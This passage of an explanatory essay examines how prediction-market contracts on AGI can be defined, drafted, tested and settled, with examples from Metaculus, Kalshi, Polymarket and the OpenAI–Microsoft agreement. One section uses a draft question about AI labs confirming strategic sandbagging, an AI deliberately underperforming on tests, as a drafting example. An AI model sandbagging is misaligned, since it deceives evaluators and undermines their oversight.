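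An exchange could instead require most of the parts. AGI Society describes a list of ten tasks from Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. If a system had an independent 80% chance on each task, it would pass all ten 11% of the time and at least eight 68% of the time. One neglected test could no longer prevent a YES resolution, but the contract could also resolve YES without the system passing the two tasks that mattered most to a particular trader.

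### Do forecasters answer the title or the rules?

A common complaint about the Metaculus questions is that forecasters answer the title. They see "general AI system", think about when AI will seem generally intelligent, and pay little attention to specific criteria such as the requirement to assemble a model Ferrari.

Some of the forecasts fit this complaint. Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median answer in mid-2026 was 28.1. Adding this to the median date for weak AGI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first "general AI system". Medians don't have to add up, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for the stricter question. Still, the order makes more sense if many forecasters were thinking of the everyday meaning of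 at least one title.

The usual reply is that forecasters who ignore the rules will eventually score worse, since their scores depend on them. Some people clearly do read the rules. In the comments on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader gave *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system as reasons for betting on NO.

| When people made the forecast | Median, weaker question | Median, stricter question |
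|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| About mid-2022 | October 2042 | |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The first three rows come from The Decoder, a news site, and the next two from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020) and Longterm Wiki. Between 2023 and 2026, the weaker question's median moved about 20 months later even though AI improved greatly. Forecasters answering only the title should have moved it earlier. The delay makes more sense if they had noticed that nobody was running the tests.

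Forecasters probably do some of both, and readers have even less reason to look at the rules. The Decoder explained the criteria in its article but presented the forecast as a prediction of human-like AI by 2026. Anyone who remembers only the headline might think the forecasters were wrong about AI, when the unmet criteria may be the ones that involve a discontinued contest and an old video game.

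A forecast can't be checked without a definition of what it predicts. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on whether AGI predictions can be graded, discusses the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by investor Nathan Benaich. The report's last prediction for the coming year is simply "AGI 2027". Benaich graded his previous ten predictions as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. He says he judges a prediction with several conditions on all of them, but "AGI 2027" has none.

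Lee contrasts it with the definition used by LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date was 2050, about 20 years after the median on Metaculus' stricter question. Different people made the two sets of forecasts, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap. But a headline that gave either date for "AGI" would not tell readers which definition the forecasters used.

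### A score instead of a checklist

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the pass-or-fail list with a score. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measures this using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's results on many mental tests correlate. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and the paper adapts ten of them, each worth 10% of the total.

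| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

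A score shows partial progress that a pass-or-fail checklist would miss. Both models would fail a test that required passing every part, but the totals show how much changed in two years, and the rows show in which abilities. The zeros for storing memories mean that neither model could, for example, reliably recall the next day what a user had told it.

A binary contract still needs a threshold. Suppose an exchange lists "Will an AI reach an AGI score of 90% by the end of 2028?" A system with full marks in nine abilities and a zero for storing memories would resolve it YES. Raising the threshold to 100%, the level at which Hendrycks and colleagues would call a system AGI, excludes that system but brings back the checklist's problem, since one failed task would resolve the contract NO.

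*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average so that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five knowledge subjects and zero in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average is 80, but its geometric mean is 6.3.

The geometric mean of any set of values that includes a zero is zero, so the 6.3 depends on replacing the zero with a small number. The result implies that this number is 0.0001, because (100⁴ × 0.0001)^(1/5) = 6.3. Using 1 instead would give 39.8. By the same method, GPT-5's total of 57% becomes about 15% with 0.0001 and 39% with 1. A contract with a 30% threshold could therefore resolve YES or NO depending on a technical choice that few traders would notice.

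The rules would also have to name a tester. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as "not an automatic evaluation nor a dataset". They specify types of tasks, let anyone assess a system by hand, and encourage people to use the best tests available at the time. The definition would therefore remain usable if any one test were discontinued, as the Loebner Prize was. But two careful testers could choose different tasks and score the same system at 88% and 91%.

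Google DeepMind's approach is even harder to turn into a yes or no. Its *Levels of AGI* rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the framework placed leading language models at its first level, "Emerging AGI", and described "Competent AGI" as a level no public system had reached. DeepMind's later cognitive taxonomy breaks intelligence into separate faculties. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), describes the result as a cognitive profile, which helps researchers see where a system is weak. A contract would also need a rule for turning the profile into a yes or no, such as "above the human median in every faculty", and that rule would in effect define AGI for the contract.

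### Growth, jobs and revenue

Economic measures avoid arguments about what intelligence is. OpenAI's charter defines AGI partly in economic terms, as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A contract on transformative AI can go further and pay out only if growth, employment or revenue crosses a threshold, with no assessment of the systems themselves.

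Definitions that look similar can produce very different forecasts. Aguilera Briones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. In the same survey, the date for an even chance of full automation of labor was 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to explain if the machines would be both better and cheaper.

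Economic effects may also lag far behind AI's abilities. Metaculus asks what annual growth in world output will be five years after AGI. In mid-2026 the median forecast was 7.4%, and the middle half ran from 3.4% to 11.6%. On these figures, growth five years after AGI would fall short of a contract's 12% threshold more than three-quarters of the time. Only 35 people had made forecasts, so the numbers are rough. As with the bet on explosive growth, the winner may also value a payout less during a boom that large.

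Employment can also fall below a threshold for reasons unrelated to AI. The median forecast for the share of Americans with jobs five years after AGI was 39.7%, compared with around 60% in 2025. A contract with a threshold of 52%, well below the 2025 level, would have paid YES in April 2020, when the pandemic pushed the share down to about 51%. Adding "because of AI" to the rules would exclude a pandemic, but the resolver would then have to decide what caused the fall, which economists might debate for years.

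Contracts on AI revenue can also be disputed, even though companies count revenue in dollars. The AI 2025 survey, which collected forecasts about that year's progress, ran into a dispute about the starting figure for AI companies' revenue, which was about $4.5 billion on one account and $6.4 billion on another. If a contract pays when revenue triples, the target is $13.5 billion from the lower baseline and $19.2 billion from the higher one, so final revenue of $16 billion would resolve it yes from the lower baseline and no from the higher one. Private companies also don't have to publish audited accounts, and a month's revenue multiplied by twelve can differ greatly from the revenue of the past year. A contract on an absolute figure, such as $16 billion in a calendar year, at least doesn't depend on the baseline.

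The reported profit test in OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft was less concrete than its $100 billion figure suggests. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's systems had to "have the ability to generate" those profits. Judging that ability requires a forecast, whereas an accountant could check profits already earned.

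### Panels of experts

If no measurement is good enough, the rules can appoint people to decide. The Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 relied on agreement among unspecified "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet, saying such experts are biased. Metaculus' committee of three for the stricter question is better specified, but the author's choice of experts could still decide the outcome.

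A panel reduces the effect of individual mistakes when its members agree on what the question means. If three judges each have an independent 20% chance of error, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. But two experts can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define the term differently. Suppose 60% of experts use a definition that the system meets and 40% use one that it doesn't. A random panel of three will vote YES 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 will do so about 98% of the time. The larger panel makes the outcome more predictable, but its vote reflects which definition is more popular.

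The best-known panel for verifying AGI was part of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI. This ended OpenAI's sole power to declare AGI, which had worried Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first.

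This design protected Microsoft from a false declaration, but the published terms gave the panel no power to act if OpenAI achieved AGI but didn't declare it. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or describe its voting procedure. In February 2026 the two companies said their contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but they didn't publish it.

Two months later the companies removed the main reason for having a panel. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a license, now non-exclusive, to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, and Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect.

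Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the public documents don't explain why the companies made the change or whether the panel still has any function. The companies may have wanted predictable payments. Even so, two companies with skilled lawyers and billions of dollars at stake tried a decision by one party, a profit test and a panel, and then replaced them with fixed dates. Unlike thousands of strangers holding a contract on an exchange, they could renegotiate when a definition became inconvenient.

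### Whether a contested concept can be split into parts

People have often made progress on a vague concept by replacing it with something they can check, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. Temperature, for example, serves most of the same purposes as "warm" but is precise and doesn't depend on who is speaking. Alan Turing did something similar when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a conversation game. On this view, anyone who thinks a list of tests misses part of general intelligence should say which ability is missing. The drafter can then add a test for it, and each addition narrows the disagreement.

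Several features of the AGI questions support this view. Most of their parts are clear enough that strangers could agree on the result if somebody ran the test. Hendrycks and colleagues found a specific gap in long-term memory that a general argument about "real understanding" would probably have missed. A better drafter could have avoided the worst problems with the weaker Metaculus question, which come from a lapsed prize and an unverifiable condition on training data.

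The opposing view is that each list replaces AGI with a different concept. Aguilera Briones draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who argued that people will always dispute some concepts, such as "art" and "democracy", because using them involves a value judgment. To call a system generally intelligent is partly to say that its abilities are the ones that matter. More evidence about the system can't settle which abilities matter, and neither can a longer list, since somebody has to choose what goes on it.

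Aguilera Briones tested how much the choice of definition matters by checking one claim against five types of definition. The claim was that AI in 2024 and 2025 was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Those based on DeepMind's levels, psychological testing or the ability to learn new skills did not, and economic definitions gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so other people might get different results. But Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult as their standard and score GPT-5 at 57%, so the same standard can produce either verdict.

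Many critics had considered efficient learning the missing ability, but after Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 with one harness, the debate moved to other abilities. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told ACS, the publication of Australia's professional computing body, that the test covers only part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means "there will never be a single test". 虎嗅网 reports that Astra could work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%, so it would meet a four-hour requirement at the first rate and miss it at the second.

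Huxiu treats the continuing disagreement as a sign that AGI hasn't arrived, because a system that had crossed the threshold would end the argument. But if Gallie is right, some people would still dispute whether a much stronger system was AGI, for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

Splitting the definition into a list of tests lets a contract settle cleanly, provided the tests still exist and somebody is willing to run them. But a YES will mean only that a system passed those tests, not necessarily that it is AGI. A few traders seem to recognize this. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% in one snapshot, although only a handful of people had traded. It resolves when the Metaculus question does, based on whether its creator would be comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

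Still, the lists provide some evidence about general intelligence. The definitions differ most in how they classify systems like GPT-5 and Astra, which are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. A system that passed both Metaculus lists, scored 100% on the Hendrycks test and did most office work for less than a human wage would leave little practical disagreement. An exchange could list a separate contract for each of these criteria, without mentioning AGI in the titles. If the Ferrari contract traded at 20 cents and the others at 90, a reader would know that traders saw robotics as the main remaining obstacle.

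## Drafting the rules and testing them before trading

Splitting AGI into separate contracts makes each claim narrower, but each contract still needs rules that strangers with money at stake will read the same way. The best time to find a flaw is before trading starts, when a drafter can change the wording without taking money from anyone.

### The drafting procedure

Platforms' advice to question writers, together with the failures described so far, suggests seven steps:

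1. State the claim in one sentence, including any threshold. Make the title claim neither more nor less than the rules do.
2. Name one primary source, then list fallbacks in the order in which the resolver should try them.
3. Give a start and an end as calendar dates with a time zone, and say whether the event or its publication has to fall between them.
4. Define every word that two reasonable people could read differently. In a benchmark contract, the test conditions belong here.
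5. List the foreseeable edge cases and give the outcome for each.
6. Say what happens if the source closes, moves or never publishes the necessary fact.
7. Name the resolver, and say how much discretion the resolver has.

The choice of source can change the outcome even for an event as simple as the highest temperature in New York City. Gebele and Matthes point out that Kalshi's contract uses a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's uses one at LaGuardia Airport. Rules that name no source are worse. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), which tests language models as traders, excluded a Kalshi contract that depended on AI rankings because its rules let Kalshi choose the ranking.

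A source can also remain available but not provide the information needed to settle the contract. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a contract on the exchange Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched a missile, but the department refused to confirm the details, citing national security, and the contract paid NO. A drafter who cares about the launch itself needs a second source in case the first won't confirm it. In its *Question Approval Checklist*, Metaculus asks question writers whether they want to forecast what the source will report or the "true answer", and assumes the latter unless they say otherwise.

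Ordinary words can cause as much trouble as technical ones. Gil also describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a cultured meat product for less than $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant, as selling or as "regularly". One candidate was a test kitchen that at first gave its food away. The bettors had to bring in an arbiter.

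Traders can misprice a contract when its rules don't cover an edge case. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a contract about Iran whose price fell almost to zero because traders agreed that a rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter jet didn't count under the rules. The contract then resolved against them because they had misjudged how the resolver would read the wording, even though they had the facts right.

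Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* also limit the last step to about 15 minutes of an administrator's time per question, with exceptions for important ones. A contract that requires the resolver to audit a company's test logs would exceed that limit.

### The clairvoyance test

A drafter can test rules by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future fact, including unpublished test results and private conversations, but has no opinion about what words mean. The rules pass if the clairvoyant could declare the outcome without asking the drafter anything. Howard's *Decision Analysis* calls this the clarity test. Metaculus associates it with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments.

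Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that does poorly on the clairvoyance test. The clairvoyant would know everything the AI ever did, but would still have to ask what counts as a goal and whether a goal that emerged during training was "supplied".

Rules can pass this test and still be impossible for an ordinary resolver to apply. A set of draft questions about AI opens with *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging by 2027?* Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. The rules define their main terms, name the companies and outside testers whose confirmation counts, and give dates with a time zone. But they also allow a YES based on "credible private confirmation". This can pass the test because a clairvoyant would know about a private email from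 a laboratory, but a trader might lose money because of a message that nobody else can read.

The same question has simpler flaws. "By 2027" in the title suggests a deadline at the start of that year, but the rules run until December 31, 2027. The title also requires a laboratory to confirm the sandbagging, while the rules accept confirmation from an outside tester. The next question in the set counts publications up to July 1, 2027, but resolves at noon UTC that day, so it is unclear whether a paper published at 3 pm counts.

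A drafter therefore needs a second test, which is whether someone with only the named sources could settle the contract on the settlement date. The Tradesports contract passes both tests, yet it paid NO after a launch. Gil calls such rules misaligned rather than ambiguous. *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance, because questions that everyone can settle tend to be about small things.

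### Three drafts of one contract

Suppose an exchange wants a contract on whether AI can do a software engineer's job. The first draft repeats the claim:

> The contract resolves to YES if AI can do a software engineer's job by the end of 2028. Otherwise it resolves to NO.

Imagine that in November 2028 a payroll company with ten engineers gives an AI agent all its bug reports and feature requests. The agent completes nine out of ten without help, and eight engineers leave. The other two talk to customers, decide what to build and take over when something breaks. Anna says AI is doing the job of the eight who left, but Ben says the job is what the remaining two still do. They agree on every fact and disagree only about what counts as the job, so even a clairvoyant couldn't settle the contract.

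Drafters can fix this by replacing the job with projects that somebody can mark as finished or unfinished. The contract then no longer covers dealing with customers, priorities and emergencies, which may be the parts of the job that are hardest for AI.

> The contract resolves to YES if, before January 1, 2029, a credible test shows an AI system completing at least 80% of a representative set of software projects without human help. Each project must be one that would take an experienced engineer at least 40 hours.

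Suppose a start-up reports that its system completed 17 of 20 projects, or 85%. Its staff chose the projects, and an employee restarted the system whenever it stalled. A university tests the same system on 50 other projects and reports 62%. Whether the contract pays depends on what "credible", "representative" and "without human help" mean.

The next repair ties the contract to a single test. Suppose an invented body, the Larkfield Institute, holds a yearly trial in which AI systems carry out 50 projects for paying clients, each at least 40 hours of work for an experienced engineer. The third draft follows the seven steps:

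> 1. Claim: The contract resolves to YES if the institute accepts at least 80% of one AI system's projects in the 2028 Larkfield Trial. Otherwise it resolves to NO.
> 2. Source: The resolver will use the results table on the institute's website or, if the table is unavailable, the institute's written report.
> 3. Dates: The institute must publish the result between 00:00 UTC on July 1, 2028 and 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2028. The resolver will read the source at 12:00 UTC on January 15, 2029, and will ignore later corrections.
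> 4. Definitions: An "AI system" is a set of models and software that its developer submits before the trial and does not change afterwards. The institute "accepts" a project if at least two of its three reviewers approve the first version delivered.
> 5. Edge cases: A project fails if anyone but the AI system writes code for it, or if anyone but the client gives the system instructions. Restarting a stalled system is allowed. If the institute withdraws up to ten projects, the 80% applies to the rest, without rounding. A system that the public cannot use still counts.
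> 6. Missing source: If the institute publishes no results between the dates in rule 3, or withdraws more than ten projects, the contract is void and the exchange will refund both sides.
> 7. Resolver: Two members of the exchange's staff will apply these rules. They may ask the institute to explain its results but may not use another test.

A developer could still exploit these rules by entering several versions of one system, much like publishing the best of several runs. If each entry has a 72% chance of success on each project, a single entry has about a 13% chance of reaching 40 out of 50, but the chance that at least one of ten independent entries does so is about 76%. The exchange could count only one entry per developer, which the developer would have to name before the trial. This would make the contract only slightly less relevant, although it might then resolve NO just because a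 developer had named the wrong version.

The larger problem is that the contract depends on one trial. If the leading AI companies refuse to hand their systems to outsiders, the contract could resolve NO in a year when software companies replace most of their engineers with AI. *Best practices for question writing* calls a related problem a "trivial pathway". Its example is a question on when an AI will beat people at the video game *Angry Birds*. So few researchers were entering the yearly competition that the forecast depended mainly on whether anyone competent would enter.

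We can illustrate the size of these drawbacks by putting invented numbers into the formula for a proxy with an imperfect resolver, (*h* − *f*)(1 − *a* − *b*). Suppose Anna uses "can do the job" to mean that AI could take over most of a typical engineer's work. The last column shows how much higher the chance of the contract settling as YES is if that claim is true than if it is false.

| Draft | Written event occurs if the claim is true | Written event occurs if the claim is false | Resolver's error rate in each direction | Rise in the chance of YES |
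|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0% | 30% | 40 points |
| Second | 90% | 20% | 15% | 49 points |
| Third | 70% | 15% | 2% | 53 points |

The third draft is far better for traders because it cuts their risk of a wrong decision from 15% to 2%, but Anna gains only four points from it. If more companies stayed away and the 70% fell to 60%, the third draft would be worth 43 points to her, less than the second draft.

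Some drafters would therefore stop drafting earlier and rely on judgment. *Systematizing Epistemics* contrasts writing the details in advance with stating principles and a procedure for deciding them when they matter. Gil thinks ambiguity can even help when a trusted arbiter will follow the spirit of the question. The second draft, with a named arbiter, would suit a bet between two friends better than a contract on an exchange.

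### Several narrow contracts instead of one

Because narrow questions can lose relevance, Tetlock suggests asking a cluster of them, each of which shifts the answer to the broad question a little. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock say in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that these questions should correlate strongly with the outcome of interest but weakly with one another.

Suppose Anna puts the chance of her broad claim at 40%, and the Larkfield contract pays YES. On the figures in the table, and ignoring resolver errors, a pass is about 4.7 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.70 / 0.15). Her odds rise from 0.67 to 3.1, or a probability of 76%. A NO would have lowered her probability from 40% to 19%. Suppose a second contract asks whether job advertisements for software engineers will halve, which she thinks has a 50% chance if the claim is true and a 20%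 chance if it isn't. If both contracts pay YES, she reaches 89%, assuming the two outcomes are independent once she knows whether the claim is true. A second programming test would add much less, since a system that did well on one would probably do well on the other.

The same reasoning can help an exchange choose what to list. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled generalist forecasters, and produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change those people's views on AI risk. They measured each question's value of information, which rises with how much the answer is likely to change a forecast. A clear contract still scores close to zero if its outcome would change nobody's mind.

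### What disputed contracts have in common

*What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) provides the best evidence on which rules lead to disputes. They collected 802,863 resolved Polymarket contracts from January 2023 to May 2026 and used only information available when each contract opened. Dispute records existed for 529,408 of the contracts, and traders had formally challenged the resolution of 1,634 of those, or 0.31%. Kota's figure of 1.5% is about five times as high, but it is a share of proposed outcomes, not contracts.

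The disputed contracts carried 5.8% of the trading volume in the whole sample, and 8.6% of the volume among contracts with dispute records. In the second group, disputed contracts averaged about 28 times the mean volume. Traders who lose large sums have a reason to challenge the resolution, and a dispute can itself attract trading. A flawed contract with $300 at stake may never be challenged, so the 0.31% dispute rate is not an estimate of how many contracts have unclear rules.

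Dispute rates varied almost fiftyfold by type of source:

| What the contract resolves from | Contracts | Dispute rate |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Official sports source | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The contract's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment-industry references, such as box-office trackers | 475 | 3.79% |

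The last rate comes from only 18 disputes. Contracts on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a keyword had a rate of 1.64%.

These differences could partly reflect subject matter, since sports results are easier to establish than political ones. Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore compared each disputed contract with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute, with a 95% range of 14% to 34%. Their formula for reading difficulty uses the length of words and sentences. Cutting the average sentence from 30 words to 20 lowers the score by 3.9 grades, which corresponds to cutting the odds of a dispute by more than half. But shorter sentences may not prevent disputes, because events that are hard to describe may also be hard to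 settle.

In separate models that adjusted for topic and quarter, contracts with no source that the software could identify had about five times the odds of those with a mechanical feed. Compared with having no source, naming a free public source was associated with 44% lower odds, and naming a paywalled or restricted one with 82% lower odds. Restricted sources may be more reliable, or people may be less likely to challenge a figure they can't see, so this result alone doesn't justify choosing sources that traders can't read.

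Contracts with at least one clause on an edge case, such as a postponement, a tie or an unavailable source, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. Among contracts with such a clause, those that covered edge cases more fully had about a quarter of the odds. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that drafters add these clauses when they expect trouble, so having one is a sign of a risky contract, and more thorough clauses may reduce the risk. If so, deleting the clauses to make a contract look safer would be a mistake.

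All these results are associations. Cryptocurrency and finance make up 45% of the sample and sports 28%, and more than 340,000 contracts depend only on whether a cryptocurrency rises or falls in a 15-minute window. Mahrous and Di Pietro report no separate figure for AI, so traders shouldn't assume that the 0.31% rate holds for contracts on AI milestones.

The comparison by source is more useful. A contract on whether a company will announce AGI resembles the keyword contracts, which drew disputes at about five times the overall rate. Metaculus advises in its checklist against most questions that depend on somebody saying particular words, because a public figure under pressure will often choose vaguer ones, as Brockman did at Astra's launch. A benchmark contract is more like one with a data feed, but benchmark makers change their tests more often than stock exchanges change how they calculate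 prices, so its risk of dispute probably lies between those of keyword and data-feed contracts.

Precise rules don't seem to drive traders away. Mahrous and Di Pietro scored contracts by adding one point each for an explicit source, a date and a specific figure, and subtracting points for vague phrases. Half the contracts that scored zero reached $1,000 in trading, compared with 83% of those that scored three.

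### Testing the rules on readers

Drafters know what they meant the rules to say, so they can easily miss other readings. A better test is to give the rules to people who didn't help write them, along with invented scenarios that state all the relevant facts. Each reader works alone, chooses an outcome for each scenario, and marks the sentence in the rules that they based it on.

Suppose five readers settle 20 scenarios for the Larkfield contract. They agree unanimously on 14, split four to one on four, and split three to two on two. Five readers make ten pairs. In a four-to-one split, six pairs agree, and in a three-to-two split, four do. The average agreement is

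(14 × 1 + 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4) / 20 = 86%.

Some of this would happen by chance. If 40% of all answers were YES and 60% were NO, two readers answering at random in those proportions would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. A common correction, called kappa, divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

(0.86 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.71.

The correction matters because easy scenarios inflate the raw figure. If 95% of the answers were NO, readers would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so a raw agreement of 95% would give a kappa of only 0.47. No published study seems to measure agreement on prediction-market rules this way, so an exchange would have to choose its own passing score. The scenarios on which readers disagree are more useful than the score because they show which sentences to rewrite.

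In one such scenario, the institute might publish the trial's first results at 8 pm in New York on December 31, 2028. That is 1 am on January 1 in UTC, so the contract is void, but a reader who looks only at "2028" will answer YES. In another, a client answers 200 questions from the system and in effect designs the software for it. The rules let clients give instructions, so the project counts, though some readers will feel that it shouldn't.

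The people who write the scenarios should try to find flaws in the rules. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a question on whether a government will nationalize an AI laboratory. It says the carmaker Ford has a self-driving research division, so the question could resolve YES if the United States nationalized Ford for reasons unrelated to AI. Gil reports that Polymarket offered bounties of hundreds of dollars to people who found flaws in its resolution criteria.

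Gil also describes Augur, a prediction market that let traders buy a contract that paid out if a question turned out to be invalid. Readers could use that contract's price to estimate part of the ambiguity, which they otherwise can't subtract from the price of YES. But in an earlier version of Augur, scammers profited from creating invalid questions on purpose.

An exchange with thousands of new contracts can't test all of them on five readers. A statistical model by Mahrous and Di Pietro could help it choose which ones to test. The 5% of contracts that the model rated riskiest accounted for 27% of later disputes. Even in that group, traders disputed only about 1.7% of contracts, and language models can't reliably predict disputes either.

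### Automated drafting and its error rates

Software can also write the rules. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system of language-model agents that search the web. It started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and worked in four stages:

1. One agent turned each text into rough questions, 14,073 in total.
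2. Another added definitions, dates with a time zone, and a source that should exist when the question closed.
3. Further agents rated each question. It survived only with the top rating for quality, for clarity, and for whether an agent could resolve it later.
4. The system removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions, about one in nine.

After the questions closed, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro resolved each one, and a fourth, running on Claude Opus 4.5, settled disagreements. An expert then resolved a random sample of 100, which took an average of 13 minutes each even with AI assistance. The expert thought three should be void, and found that the agents had answered two questions wrongly and failed to void two others.

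From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions needed voiding (95% range 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the software resolved 4.9% wrongly (95% range 1.6% to 9.8%). They put Metaculus' historical rate of voided questions at about 8%. The comparison somewhat favors the software, because its questions all closed within about three months, while many on Metaculus stay open for years, leaving more time for problems to arise.

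All three questions that needed voiding lacked data. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources had never published the required figures for the other two. The drafting agent's instructions required that a source "ABSOLUTELY" exist at the deadline, but two questions with this flaw still passed every check. A drafter can catch many such errors by trying to settle the contract with last year's figure from the named source.

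The three Gemini agents disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions, or 8.7%. This is the study's closest approximation to a measure of agreement between independent readers, but it combines disagreements caused by unclear rules with those caused by poor research. Two agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions. The agents did worst when they had to search a database or establish that an obscure event had not happened. A contract on whether any small company has announced AGI would require the second kind of research.

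The instructions also show how automated drafting can lose relevance. They treat faithfulness to the original question as desirable but less important than quality, and suggest replacing a question about a war between China and Taiwan with one about a count of missiles. The resulting 12 topics include hurricanes, court cases and space launches, but not AI. If given the claim about software engineers, such a system would probably produce something like the third draft, without noting how much of a software engineer's job it had left out.

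Language models may be more useful as test readers, because an exchange could cheaply run hundreds of invented scenarios through them. The exchange should use models from several companies. The three Gemini agents alone would have voided none of the 1,499 questions, so an exchange relying on their agreement would have missed every case the rules didn't cover.

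## Settling the contract and handling disputes

Someone has to apply an exchange's rules to what happened, even when those rules are well drafted and tested. Platforms give this job to different people, who have different reasons to do it well.

### Kalshi: staff and a board committee

Kalshi's staff settle most contracts on their own, and a committee takes the hard ones:

1. Staff check the named source and, if the answer is clear, declare YES or NO.
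2. If it isn't, Kalshi can open a review under Rule 7.1 of its rulebook, which postpones payment. The Outcome Review Committee, a committee of the company's board, then decides.
3. If nobody can determine the outcome, Rule 6.3(c) lets Kalshi pay both sides at the last traded price.

Under Kalshi's 2024 rulebook, the board could overrule its other committees but not this one. That prevents the chief executive, who chairs the board, from overturning a ruling through it, but the committee is still part of the company.

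Kalshi has no direct stake in who wins, so it has no reason to fight payouts the way Rahman and colleagues say some bookmakers do. But it does want to avoid angry customers and trouble with the CFTC. Contracts typically fail because of a vague word in Kalshi's own rules, which Kalshi then has to interpret. Paying both sides may look safer to Kalshi than issuing a ruling that draws attention to its bad drafting.

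Traders who disagree with an outcome have few options. Kalshi's rulebook has a chapter on arbitration, but DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* reports that Kalshi offers no formal arbitration or independent appeal over an outcome. A trader can complain to the CFTC, which has power over the exchange. In July 2026, for example, Kalshi planned to force the closure of some contracts involving Michigan residents after a state court order. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended the plan and directed Kalshi to fulfill the trades. That case was about who could hold contracts rather than how a contract should resolve.

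### Polymarket: bonds and votes

Polymarket uses UMA's "optimistic oracle", a system that accepts a proposed answer unless somebody objects:

1. A user proposes an outcome and posts a bond, usually $750. If nobody challenges it within two hours, the outcome is final, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward, usually $5.
2. A first challenge cancels the proposal and starts a new round.
3. A second challenge leads to a debate of 24 to 48 hours on UMA's Discord server, followed by a vote of about 48 hours. Each voter's weight depends on how many UMA tokens they have staked.
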